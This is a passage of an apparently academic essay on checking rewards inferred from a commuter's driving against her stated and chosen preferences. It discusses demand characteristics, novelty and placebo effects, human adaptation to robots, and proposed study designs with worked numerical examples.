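If the commuter's words, driving and choices all fit the same reward, that reward seems more likely to be right, but how much more depends on whether they could have failed to fit. A reward inferred from her driving will usually fit that driving whether or not it captures what she wants, so that fit is weak evidence. Her words and choices are better tests, as long as they concern a trade-off on which plausible rewards differ.

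Suppose the software infers from her driving that avoiding a close approach is worth about 0.6 minutes to her. A rival theory is that she drives close out of habit, and as a passenger would give up 1.25 minutes to avoid it. Suppose she says she would accept one close approach to save a full minute, and later picks such a ride without being told how the rides differ. Her statement and her choice would both support the inferred reward over the rival theory. Saying that she likes "safe but efficient" driving would not favor either theory.

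The two answers also need to be independent. Suppose again that the reward has an even chance of being right, and that each answer agrees with it 90 percent of the time if it is right and 60 percent of the time if it is wrong. If the answers are independent and both agree with the reward, the chance that it is right rises to 69 percent.

Now suppose that half of the wrong rewards reflect a mistaken self-image. The driver thinks of herself as calm, drives calmly because she knows the car is recording her, says she wants a calm ride, and picks the one labeled "calm." Both answers, what she says and what she picks, then always agree with the wrong reward. With the other wrong rewards, each answer agrees only 20 percent of the time. A single answer still agrees with a wrong reward 60 percent of the time overall, and agreement from one answer raises the chance that the reward is right to 60 percent.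 Agreement from both now raises it to only 61 percent.

In Basu and colleagues' replay study, participants said they wanted a car that drove as they did, according to Tolbert and Nojoumian. Their choices seemed to agree, since they tended to prefer the ride they thought was their own driving, but they were often wrong about which ride that was. An engineer who relied on that agreement might have copied their driving and given many of them a car they liked less. The mistake was visible only because the study had recordings of their driving, which didn't depend on how participants saw themselves.

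A recording is less useful for this if the person behaves differently because she is being recorded. A driver would find it harder to match her self-image over weeks of ordinary commuting than in one simulator session, and unlabeled rides would make it harder for her to choose by label. Neither measure removes the problem entirely, since she could still pick the ride that feels most like how she believes she drives.

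## Demand characteristics and novelty effects in the ratings

How researchers introduce a car can change how people rate it. If a commuter hears that a car has learned from her driving, she may guess that the researchers hope she will like it and want to please them. She may also expect a personalized car to be better, or value it because she spent an afternoon teaching it. Any of these could raise her rating even if the car drove like an ordinary one.

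Approval then becomes weaker evidence that the inferred reward is right. In the earlier example, one approval raised the chance that it was right from 50 to 60 percent. If a flattering introduction turns half of the rejections into approvals, the approval rates for right and wrong rewards rise from 90 and 60 percent to 95 and 80 percent, and an approval raises the chance to only 54 percent. A rejection is still as strong evidence as before, but there are half as many of them.

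### Guessing the hypothesis and pleasing the experimenter

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, measured bias from demand characteristics in 450 short interviews with men in Bangalore, India. In the first experiment, 200 men each watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer pointed to one phone and said it used her new video player, then asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same. Half were students at an elite science institute and half were auto rickshaw drivers. One interviewer was a local woman who spoke the drivers' language, and the other was a foreigner who needed a translator to talk to them.

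| Interviewer and participants | Preferred the interviewer's phone | Preferred the other phone | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign interviewer, drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Local interviewer, drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Foreign interviewer, students | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Local interviewer, students | 24 | 14 | 12 |

Only 56 of the 200 participants correctly answered that the videos looked the same. Of the 144 who reported a difference, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone.

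In the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer didn't link herself to either phone, 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the worse video. When she presented the worse one as hers, 10 of 50 students preferred it. Among the drivers, 18 of 50 preferred it when the interviewer was local and 27 of 50 when she was foreign.

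Both interviewers gave the drivers the same hint about which phone to favor, so the hint alone can't explain why the foreigner got more favorable answers. The drivers may have been more eager to please a visitor of higher status. But the local interviewer was also there to translate for the foreigner, so the drivers may have been responding to two people instead of one. The difference is only just significant in the second experiment (p = .049) and isn't significant in the first.

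Many participants seem to have believed what they said. One student who had watched two identical videos told the interviewer that "your version was somewhat smoother and less pixelated." Letting people rate in private would therefore remove only part of the bias.

The interviewer's script also called her player "new," which may have mattered as much as its being hers. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, tested the effect of that word separately. They gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as color and in a label that said "old" or "new." Up to 77 percent of participants preferred the version labeled "new." By comparison, 72 percent of Dell's participants who had a preference chose the interviewer's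 phone. The word "new" could therefore account for much of the bias in Dell's first experiment, though not for the difference between the two interviewers.

Neither experiment used a robot. The student results probably apply better to robotics studies, which often recruit at universities. Of the 50 students, 38 still chose the better video when the interviewer favored the worse one. Demand characteristics are therefore unlikely to make people prefer a robot that plainly fails, like Palan and colleagues' arm when it stayed away from the goal. They are more likely to bias ratings when the behaviors are hard to tell apart, as two personalized driving styles often are.

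Robotics researchers know about the problem but seldom measure it. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes a study that made use of it. The researchers asked people to keep a small robot from falling off a table, expecting that they would touch the robot because they wanted to satisfy the experimenter. *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023) reports pilot studies for an experiment in which a person secretly controlled a robot that participants believed was autonomous. The researchers looked for anything that might reveal the secret or influence participants' behavior, including the instructions, the practice session and background noise.

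Removing every cue is probably impossible. As Dell and colleagues explain, participants who get no obvious hint will still guess the study's purpose and act on that guess. Some resent the experimenter and try to disprove the hypothesis they think is being tested, so demand characteristics can also lower ratings.

### Expecting a system to adapt

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) tested whether software can have a placebo effect, helping people because they expect it to. Participants were told that an AI system would watch them through a webcam, estimate their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. There was no such system, and the puzzles came in random order.

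In their second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it, and the researchers varied which came first. People expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 61 percent in both conditions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their performance at 4.31 with the AI and 2.93 without it, averaged over their answers before and after the puzzles. The ratings fell after people tried the puzzles, but the gap between the conditions stayed about the same.

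A gap of 1.4 points is large compared with many differences in robot studies. But people were rating their own performance, not how much they liked the system. They also knew that the study compared using the system with not using it, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment ran online without an interviewer, which probably reduced the pressure to please the researchers.

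The first experiment bears more directly on learning robots. Kosch and colleagues told 93 people that mistakes would bring easier puzzles and correct answers harder ones. The difficulty didn't change this way, and anyone could have noticed. Yet these participants agreed more than a control group that the puzzles had adapted well to them (4.30 vs. 3.54 out of 7). So when people say that a robot has learned from them, they may partly be repeating what the researchers told them. Bajcsy and colleagues asked in their questionnaire whether the robot had learned, and so did Jonnavittula and Losey.

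Expectation is a bigger problem when a study compares a system that learns with one that doesn't, as Bajcsy and colleagues did with their robot arm and Schwager and colleagues did with their speed controller. When every system learns, people have reason to expect all of them to adapt. Palan and colleagues compared two ways of learning, and Jonnavittula and Losey compared three, so expectation should have raised all the ratings in each study by similar amounts. It could still have made the winning method look better than it was, but it is less likely to have decided which method won.

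Warning participants not to expect much doesn't seem to help. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some people that an AI system would improve their performance at telling letters apart, and others that it would make them worse. In fact, there was no AI. Participants had high expectations whichever description they got, and a replication confirmed that the negative description didn't lower expectations.

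Sham controls can have a similar effect. Kosch and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when they had settings to prioritize its items, even though the settings did nothing. A person who spends half an hour correcting a robot might feel more satisfied because she had a say, whether or not the robot used her corrections.

These experiments also involved software rather than robots. *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) found that real adaptation made no difference to how close people felt to a robot. People spent one session with an adaptive version of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and another with a version that didn't adapt. Their sense of closeness did change with the time they had spent with the robot. The researchers suggest that people may not have noticed the difference between the two versions.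 If everyone had met the adaptive robot second, just as Schwager and colleagues' drivers always got the learning version second, a change caused by time could have looked like an effect of adaptation.

Researchers could check for expectation effects by comparing a working system with a sham one, as drug trials do. But Kosch and colleagues found that only four of 27 human-computer interaction publications dealing with placebo effects used this control.

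### Valuing a robot one has worked on

People may also like a robot more because they have put work into it. *Psychological importance of human agency* (Sun and Sundar, 2016) tested this with 80 people and a small humanoid robot. According to The Daily Dot, one group installed the battery, connected the robot to a computer and set up its software, while the other group watched a demonstration of the same steps. Everyone then used the robot for 5 to 10 minutes and filled in a questionnaire. Those who had set it up themselves tended to rate both the robot and the interaction more positively.

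This is direct evidence about robots, but it concerns setting one up rather than teaching it. Setting up the robot may also have made people more familiar with it, so pride of ownership isn't the only possible explanation. A group that practiced on one robot and then rated another would have helped to separate the effects of familiarity and pride.

Penn State, where Sundar worked, reported that people who helped assemble their robots felt more ownership and accomplishment, but those who found the assembly or programming too difficult rated the robot lower. If teaching works the same way, a tiring method could make people dislike a robot that had learned well. Frustration with the keyboard could have lowered the ratings of Palan and colleagues' IRL arm, in addition to its failures at the task.

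Jain and colleagues' results suggest that having taught a robot sometimes raises a person's ratings of it only slightly. Their students rated movements they had taught the robot slightly higher than others, and that difference includes any effect of ownership as well as any better fit to the student's taste. With seven students, though, a moderate ownership effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

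### How ratings change after the first session

Novelty may raise some of a person's ratings and lower others.

In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026), one man ran 11 kilometers over five sessions with a robot that set his pace. His rating for fun dipped after the first session, while his willingness to use the robot again rose slightly. The researchers suggest that the runs became less fun as the novelty wore off, and that he became more willing to use the robot as his skepticism faded. One runner can't establish a general pattern, but his answers show why a study should measure enjoyment and willingness to use a system separately.

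*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) reports on a much larger study, in which researchers placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. People's evaluations dropped at first and improved after longer use, which the researchers link to the mere-exposure effect, a tendency to like things more as they become familiar. If people who disliked the robot left the study early, that could also have raised the later averages.

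Other studies found changes much sooner, or none. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot tried to get people to stand up and move during breaks. Fewer people stood up immediately in the second session than in the first, and they stayed active for less time. The researchers suggest that curiosity had worn off, and that people may be more polite to a robot they have just met. Such politeness would be an attempt to please the robot instead of the experimenter. In *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021), people played a game with a robot in three sessions, and their reported involvement with it didn't change significantly.

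The most relevant evidence for robots that learn comes from *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), in which 60 people rated a robot's usability over five sessions. The robot used one of three learning methods: one designed to keep learning without losing earlier lessons, one that trained on old and new lessons together, and simple fine-tuning, which tends to overwrite earlier lessons.

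| Session | Designed to keep learning | Trained on everything together | Simple fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 77.4 | 76.6 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 62.6 |
| 4 | 73.5 | 70.9 | 58.2 |
| 5 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 59.0 |

Ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly in the first session, but by the fifth, people rated the fine-tuned robot significantly lower than the other two. A one-session study would have missed this difference.

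A robot that overwrites earlier lessons has few to overwrite until the second session, so people may have judged the fine-tuned robot accurately each time, rather than missing its faults on the first day out of excitement. Scores for the other two methods fell by only 3 to 4 points, which may be closer to the effect of fading novelty. Even that drop could be chance, since individual scores within each group had standard deviations of 12 to 21 points in the first and last sessions.

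Researchers have not agreed on how long novelty effects last. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 120 studies in which the same people met a robot repeatedly over at least three days. One study ran for 21 days because its researchers thought novelty was unlikely to fade sooner. Another found that people's attachment to a small home robot had declined after two weeks, and a third found no sign of a novelty effect over five weekly sessions. Of the 112 studies that reported their length, 53 lasted less than a month. Only six of the 120 explicitly tried to measure the effect of novelty.

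These figures overstate how often robotics studies could detect a novelty effect, because the review left out every study with only one or two sessions. It also left out robots with little or no social role, which excludes most robot arms and cars. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) notes that most evaluations of robots that help blind people find their way last only a few hours. Schwager and colleagues' drivers spent about ten minutes with the learning version of the system before the final questionnaire, too little to show whether their satisfaction would last.

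Heavy use isn't conclusive evidence of endorsement either. *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* describes a robot that recommended wine in a small supermarket. Many of the people who used it had no intention of buying wine, and their behavior suggested a very different evaluation than the surveys did. The researchers suspect novelty was part of the reason.

Novelty may affect the ratings of some behaviors more than others, which could change which behavior people prefer. Suppose the commuter prefers the calm trip on her first day as a passenger because close approaches bother her more than when she drives, but she relaxes after a few weeks and prefers her usual trip again. Researchers who stopped the study after the first day would conclude that she didn't want her own driving style. This could explain some of the preference for defensive cars in short driving studies.

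### A design that separates the causes

Researchers can measure how much of a rating is due to the learned behavior by varying the behavior separately from what participants are told about it. Suppose everyone in a study demonstrates how they drive, and the software infers a reward for each person. The researchers then randomly assign participants to three groups. In the first group, each participant rides in a car optimized under their own inferred reward and is told that the car learned from them. Participants in the second group are told the same thing, but each rides in a car that learned from another participant. In the third group, each participant rides in a car that learned from them but is told nothing about where its behavior came from.

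Suppose the average ratings on a seven-point scale are as follows.

| Behavior | Introduced as learned from the rater | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the rater | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Learned from another person | 5.3 | Not yet measured |

People rated driving based on their own reward 5.8 when it was labeled as theirs and 5.2 when it wasn't, so the label added 0.6. They rated a stranger's driving nearly as high, at 5.3, when it carried the same label, so the match to the person added 0.5. An ordinary study would collect only the 5.8 and could mistake the label's effect for approval of the personal reward.

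Testing the stranger's behavior without a label would show whether the two effects are independent. If it scores 4.7, the label adds 0.6 and the match adds 0.5 in every comparison. If it scores 5.2, the match affects ratings only when people are told that the car learned from them. They may then be judging how well the car fits their idea of their own driving rather than how much they like the ride.

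For a fair comparison, the software should optimize the stranger's reward for the same roads and traffic, with the same planner, so that one car doesn't simply drive better. Strangers should also differ in how closely their rewards resemble the rater's. If matching the rater's own reward matters, ratings should fall as the stranger's driving becomes less like what that reward would produce.

Participants may recognize their own driving even if the rides are unlabeled. The disguise Basu and colleagues used for replayed drives would help here too. After the ratings, the researchers should ask participants what they thought the study was about and which ride they believed was based on their own driving. They can then check whether the result also holds among people who guessed wrong.

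The 0.6 for the label could still come from expectation, a wish to please or pride in having taught the car. Sham learning can help separate these. Suppose three further groups all ride in a car with the same factory settings. The first group knows this and rates the car 4.6. The second does no teaching but hears that the settings match their answers to a questionnaire, and rates it 4.9. The third spends half an hour teaching the car, unaware that this changes nothing, and rates it 5.2. Believing that the car was personalized then adds 0.3, and believing that one's own teaching shaped it adds another 0.3.

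Researchers could estimate how much of this comes from wanting to please the experimenter by having half of each group meet someone who says that another laboratory built the car and that criticism would be useful. Ideally, this person wouldn't know which behavior each participant was assigned. Because this involves deception, the researchers would have to tell participants the truth afterwards. Kosch and colleagues did so and let people withdraw their data.

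Such a study needs more people than most of the studies described so far. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2, it needs about 90 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5. It needs fewer if each person rates both their own and another person's behavior under the same label, in random order. If the differences between a person's two ratings also have a standard deviation of 1.2, about 45 people are enough to detect the effect of the match. The label should still vary between people, because people can't forget a label they have already heard.

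Finally, the same people should rate the same behavior again over several weeks. The researchers should keep each car's reward fixed so that changes in the driving can't explain changes in the ratings. If every group's ratings rise by 0.4, people have probably become more comfortable with automated driving in general, and the estimate for the match stays at 0.5. If only the label's effect shrinks, the later ratings are better evidence about the reward than the first ones. If the gap in ratings between a person's own behavior and a stranger's closes, the early advantage may have been a novelty effect, or the rides may have changed what people want.

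## How people's adaptation to a robot changes their endorsement

If the commuter dislikes her car's short gaps in the first week and approves of them a month later, she may have adapted to them, so her approval may not mean the inferred reward was right from the start. At least three kinds of adaptation could raise her approval even if the car drives exactly as it did on the first day.

She may have learned to predict the car. At first she couldn't tell whether it would brake in time, and now she knows it will. If she disliked only that uncertainty, the reward may have been right from the start and her first rating misleading.

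She may have changed her actions to suit the car. As a passenger, she scores her usual trip only 0.8 because it has four close approaches. If she starts leaving home before rush hour and the trip has only one close approach, she scores it 3.8. She now approves, but the inferred reward still puts too little weight on close approaches, so she will object again the next time she has to travel at rush hour.

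Her preferences may instead have changed. If close approaches now bother her half as much, her usual trip scores 2.8 at any hour, and the weight of −0.5 that fits her driving also fits her as a passenger. The reward is now right about her as a passenger, though it was wrong when the software inferred it.

It can be hard to tell whether a person's predictions or preferences have changed. Someone who minds close approaches less because she trusts the robot's brakes has changed her beliefs, but software that tracks only minutes and close approaches would record a change in her preference weights.

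### Adapting to a machine that doesn't learn

People can change a good deal while a machine stays the same. In *One Body, Two Minds* (Koczy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 44 people wore a robotic hand that grasped tools by itself, and they triggered and released the tools with head movements. The researchers had trained three versions of the grasping software on experts' demonstrations. Each participant did the same five tasks three times, with a different version each time and in varying order. The average time fell from 306 to 235 seconds. None of the versions learned during the study, so the improvement had to come from the people.

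When the researchers asked which version was best, 22 of 43 participants chose the one they had used last, 13 the second and 8 the first. Each version came first, second and third about equally often, so differences in quality can't explain this. People may have chosen the last version because they had become better at using the hand or because they remembered it best. Either effect would favor a learning system that everyone tries last, as participants did in Schwager and colleagues' simulator study.

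The museum study in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* shows how one measure can combine several kinds of change. Six blind people walked with a guide robot in three separate weeks. When something blocked the way, they could speak to the people nearby or press a button to have the robot speak. On average, they let the robot speak 48 percent of the time in the first week and 77 percent in the third. They also came to agree more strongly that it was better for the robot to ask people to move, even though the robot had not learned anything about them.

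In interviews, one participant said she had gradually understood that the robot's small back-and-forth movements meant "it was searching for a path," so she learned to predict them and waited. Another didn't think of using the button in the first week because she was so used to asking people herself, but she later changed what she did. A man who liked to do things for himself never used the robot's voice in the first week, used it 57 percent of the time in a noisy second week, and used it 12.5 percent of the time in the third. His wish for independence seems to have stayed the same while the crowds changed.

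### A model of willingness to switch

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a robot that estimates how willing a person is to adapt and uses the estimate to choose between leading and following. In the main task, a person and a robot turn a table to get it through a door. The table moves only if both turn it the same way. The researchers treat one direction as better because it leaves the robot's sensors facing the door.

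The model assumes that a person bases her choice on only the last few steps, three in this task. She assumes the robot's strategy is the one it used most often in those steps. If it differs from her own, she switches to it with probability α, which the researchers call her adaptability, and otherwise keeps her own.

The robot starts with five possible values of α and treats them as equally likely. The first clash doesn't change the estimate, because she hasn't yet seen which way the robot turns. If she keeps to her own direction at the next step, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results to add up to one. If she switches, it multiplies by α instead. Leaving aside a small allowance for random actions, the estimates change like this:

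| What she does after the first clash | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Keeps her direction once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Keeps her direction twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Switches at once | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

A planner then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In a version of the method for joystick control, the better goal was worth 11, the other goal was worth 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted up to 0.32. Three steps of disagreement could therefore cancel almost all of the better goal's advantage, so the robot should keep leading only if the person is likely to switch soon.

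The model treats α as fixed during a task. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) instead lets a person's stubbornness vary over time.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their robot online with 69 people, who clicked buttons and watched videos of the table turning. They kept only participants who initially preferred the direction that was worse for the robot. One group worked with the adapting robot and another with a robot that always turned the table in the direction that was better for the robot. A third group used cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles and the robot updates its reward from what the person does.

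With the adapting robot, 57 percent of people ended up using the robot's strategy, compared with 26 percent after cross-training (p = .036). People found the adapting robot more trustworthy than the one that never gave way (p = .048), though they were not significantly more satisfied with it. They rated trust and collaboration no more than half a point worse, on a five-point scale, than the cross-training group did.

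Cross-training resembles the commuter's case because people demonstrate a strategy, the robot updates a reward and acts on it, and the same people rate the robot. But about a quarter of the people who cross-trained abandoned the strategy they had said they preferred. They had seen the robot's strategy before their turn to demonstrate, and some presumably copied it. Anyone inferring a reward from those demonstrations would mistake the robot's influence for the person's own preference.

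### Trust without a change of preference

Switching to the robot's strategy doesn't show that people came to want it, because the table didn't move until the person and the robot agreed. In a follow-up, Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 people do two rounds with the adapting robot. Those who kept their own strategy in the first round, and had the robot follow it, trusted the robot more afterwards (p < .001), but only 13 percent of them switched in the second.

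In another follow-up, 58 people carried the table with the robot and then met it in a hallway, where either the person or the robot had to step aside. Of those who had not given way to the robot while carrying the table, 79 percent did not give way in the hallway either. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Learning to predict the robot had made these people less willing to accommodate it.

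In the joystick experiment in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), participants steered a robot arm to clear two bottles from a table and said which they wanted to clear first. The researchers then made the other bottle the robot's goal. Of the 16 people who used the adapting robot, 12 guided the arm to the other bottle at least once in three trials, compared with 2 of the 17 whose robot helped them reach their own choice. The adapting robot therefore probably caused most of the switching. Average trust in the adapting robot was 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than for a robot that never gave way and not significantly different from trust in the one that helped people reach their own choice.

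The other bottle was better only under the robot's reward, so participants could not have discovered a real advantage in it. Only nine of the 16 still chose it on the last trial, which means at least three went back to their first choice. They may have been accommodating the robot rather than changing their minds.

### Repeated encounters with automated cars

People can also adapt to a robot without copying it. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* treats this possibility as a repeated game. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) saw it in drivers who met the same automated car many times. The researchers had programmed the car to slow people down, for example by merging in front of them. Ten people drove 36 short encounters in a simulator and earned points for making progress, staying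 on the road and avoiding collisions. They slowed down for the car at first, but by the end they had learned to anticipate it and got significantly further. The scoring never changed, and everyone had practiced to an expert level beforehand, so the new behavior probably came from better prediction rather than a new goal.

In a later experiment with 20 drivers, a car whose controller accounted for this adaptation was still slowing people down after 30 encounters. Drivers found that car harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. The survey covered only those two points, so we can't tell from this study whether anyone approved of the car.

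Automated driving can also change how people drive by hand afterwards. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, analyzed data from 28 people in a moving simulator. The participants first followed another car by hand, keeping an average gap of 3.78 seconds. They then rode in an automated car that kept a gap of 1.5 seconds on some drives and 0.5 seconds on others. When they took over again, their average gap was 2.7 seconds. The gap shrank by 0.9 seconds after the longer automated gap and by 1.25 seconds after the shorter one.

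The first manual drive always came before the automation, so some of the change could come from drivers getting used to the simulator. That can't easily explain the 0.35-second difference between the two conditions, because the researchers varied which came first. Skottke, Debus and colleagues also found that people kept shorter gaps after riding in an automated convoy, and their study included a group that drove by hand throughout.

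People in Louw's study still did not like short gaps as passengers. After drives with a 0.5-second gap, 84 percent disagreed that the car had kept a safe distance, and most wanted a longer one. Louw and colleagues think drivers didn't notice the change in their own driving, but the evidence is mixed. After drives with the longer automated gap, people who agreed more strongly that automation had changed their driving tended to keep shorter gaps (a correlation of −.34), so some may have noticed.

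Trust in automated vehicles can grow separately from approval of how they drive. Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) found in *From Manual to Automated Driving* that using adaptive cruise control increased people's trust in automated vehicles. But people felt less safe when the gap to the car ahead didn't match their preference, and they generally preferred a longer gap than they kept when driving themselves.

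### Separating learning from adaptation

Suppose researchers randomly assign drivers to a car that learns from them or to one that never changes. Over a month, interventions fall from 50 to 20 percent of driving time with the learning car, and from 50 to 40 percent with the unchanging one. Since interventions fall by 10 percentage points even when the car doesn't change, only 20 points of the 30-point drop with the learning car can be credited to the car's learning. If the researchers had tested only the learning car, they might have credited its learning with all 30 points.

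This subtraction assumes people would adapt equally to both cars. They might not, because a car that keeps changing is harder to predict, and people may correct it more often once they see that corrections work. People may also realize they are in the control group. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of software assistants that offer unprompted help, several people with an unchanging assistant noticed that their ratings didn't seem to affect it. The researchers had included an assistant that mixed the two kinds of behavior, partly to make their hypothesis harder to guess.

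Even a fair estimate of 20 points doesn't show that the learned reward was right at the start, because the learning car may have changed its drivers' preferences more than the unchanging car did. Three further tests can help determine whether it did.

At the end of the month, the researchers can return the learning car to its first-day behavior without telling its drivers.

| Interventions after the return | Likely explanation |
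|---|---|
| 40 percent | Drivers adapted about as much as the control group, and the other 20 points came from changes in the car |
| 20 percent | Drivers changed, and they accept the original behavior as readily as the learned one |
| 60 percent | Drivers have come to want the learned behavior, or at least to expect it |

If the rate starts at 60 percent and drops within a few days, the drivers were probably surprised and had to relearn how to predict the old behavior. A rate that stays at 60 percent is better evidence that their preferences changed.

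The researchers can also ask both groups to drive by hand again and compare the new demonstrations with the originals. If each group now drives more like its own car, the cars have changed how people drive. Given Louw's results, the researchers shouldn't assume that people's preferences as passengers have changed too, so they should also let both groups choose between unlabeled rides.

Finally, people can rate the same rides again after several weeks without the car. Approval that lasts is less likely to be a novelty effect or a passing habit. If approval fades, people may have lost the preference, or they may only have forgotten how to predict the car. A short practice ride before the rating would help distinguish the two. The researchers would have to send the commuter out at rush hour to find out whether she approves only because she has learned to avoid the car's faults.

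### When new demonstrations confirm an old reward

New demonstrations are a poor check on a reward if the car has already influenced the person who gives them. Suppose the commuter keeps a gap of 3 seconds, but the software wrongly infers that she wants 2. After a month of riding in the car, her own gap has shrunk to 2.5 seconds. If a researcher compares the original reward with her new driving, the error appears to be half a second instead of a full second, and the first recordings start to look unrepresentative. If the software then learns from the new recordings and sets the gap to 2.5 seconds, the measured error disappears, but half of that improvement came from her adapting to the car.

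Louw's drivers show how this loop could move a robot's behavior away from what people want. A car that learned from their driving after the half-second rides would have inferred that they preferred shorter gaps, although most of them had just asked for longer ones.

When people have adapted to the robot, a match between their new demonstrations and the inferred reward is much weaker evidence that the reward is right. Suppose a reward has an even chance of being right, and new demonstrations would match it 90 percent of the time if it is right and 30 percent of the time if it is wrong. A match raises the chance that it is right to 75 percent. But if a month in the car makes people's driving match a wrong reward 75 percent of the time, a match raises the chance to only 55 percent.

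Continual updating doesn't solve this. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes software agents that keep revising their record of what a user wants, because preferences can change at any time. Revising makes sense when someone has a new favorite drink, but an agent that can't tell why a preference changed will treat a change it caused the same way.

Researchers can detect the loop by keeping the original recordings and varying what the car does. Suppose they randomly assign people to cars that keep either a 2-second or a 4-second gap. If each group's own driving then moves towards its car's gap, the new demonstrations partly reflect the cars' behavior. Recordings from before anyone rode in the car avoid this problem, but they may be out of date if people's preferences have changed for other reasons.

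### Whether adapted endorsement counts

One view is that approval after a month should count for more than approval on the first day. By then the commuter has ridden in heavy traffic, seen how the car brakes and learned which of her fears were unfounded. People often need experience to find out what they like, as with a new food. If she understands the car better and is happy with it, it would be odd to overrule her because she was nervous at first.

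The opposing view is that the car itself may have caused her to approve of it. If she would have grown just as fond of a car that left longer gaps, her fondness for this one is hardly evidence that its reward was right. The worry is greater when engineers design a robot to change what people do. Nikolaidis and colleagues designed a robot to lead people away from their initial preference while keeping their trust, and it did so with more than half of them. The robot's strategy was meant to help the team, but a company could use the same method to lead customers towards whatever was cheapest for the company.

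The two views differ mainly on whether she would have come to approve of almost any car. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to a car with short gaps or one with long gaps for a month, give everyone a few days in the other car, and then ask which they prefer. If 80 percent of each group choose the car they had for the month, people mostly come to approve of what they are used to. If 80 percent of both groups choose the long gaps, experience has probably helped people recognize something they want.

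The argument from familiarity also depends on whether people come to understand the system. In the AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers*, people who began with little knowledge of their driver assistance didn't understand it better after six months, and some understood it less well. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on in-vehicle automation, found that drivers tended to forget limitations they had heard of but never encountered. In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, drivers felt less need to monitor an automated motorway system the more they used it, and they paid less attention to the road.

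So the commuter's later approval may reflect a better sense of comfort but a worse sense of danger, especially if no one has braked hard in front of her that month.

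## Which evidence to follow when demonstrations and endorsements conflict

Suppose the commuter keeps a one-second gap to the car ahead when she drives, and her car infers a reward under which one second is best. As a passenger, she tries unlabeled rides with one-second and two-second gaps and picks two seconds. The replay studies suggest that many drivers are like her. The car still has to keep some gap, and its engineers could follow her driving, follow her choice of ride, pool the two as evidence about one reward, or infer separate rewards for driving and for being driven.

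### Following what she does

The argument for relying on her driving is that it has real consequences for her. Every day she accepts the risk of a short gap and gets whatever benefit it brings, while a rating has no such consequences. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) explain in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that economists have historically rejected self-reports for this reason, but argue that self-reports can help predict what people will do later, and that people sometimes act for show too. A driver may follow closely to look confident, for example.

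Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They list five factors that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing, and costs and benefits that arrive at different times. At least three could apply to the commuter. She probably never actively chose her one-second gap. She gets little feedback, because a short gap rarely leads to a crash. She also gets the benefit now, while any crash would come later.

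Their evidence comes mostly from retirement savings. When employees at four companies had to sign up for the savings plan themselves, between 25 and 43 percent had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96 percent were in the plan. Enrollment depended so much on the default that it can't simply reflect how much people wanted to save.

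The commuter's driving also reveals little about her preferences, because the gap she leaves barely affects when she arrives. Following the same car at two seconds instead of one makes her arrive one second later. If ten cars merge into the longer gap, she might lose another 20 seconds. With so little time at stake, she may never have thought about her gap.

Her choice of ride can also have real consequences. If she picks the two-second gap in a simulator, she loses nothing, but if she keeps that setting when she is late for work, she bears the consequences as a driver would. The argument from consequences is therefore a reason to prefer choices that have them to choices that don't, but not to prefer driving to riding.

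### Following what she endorses

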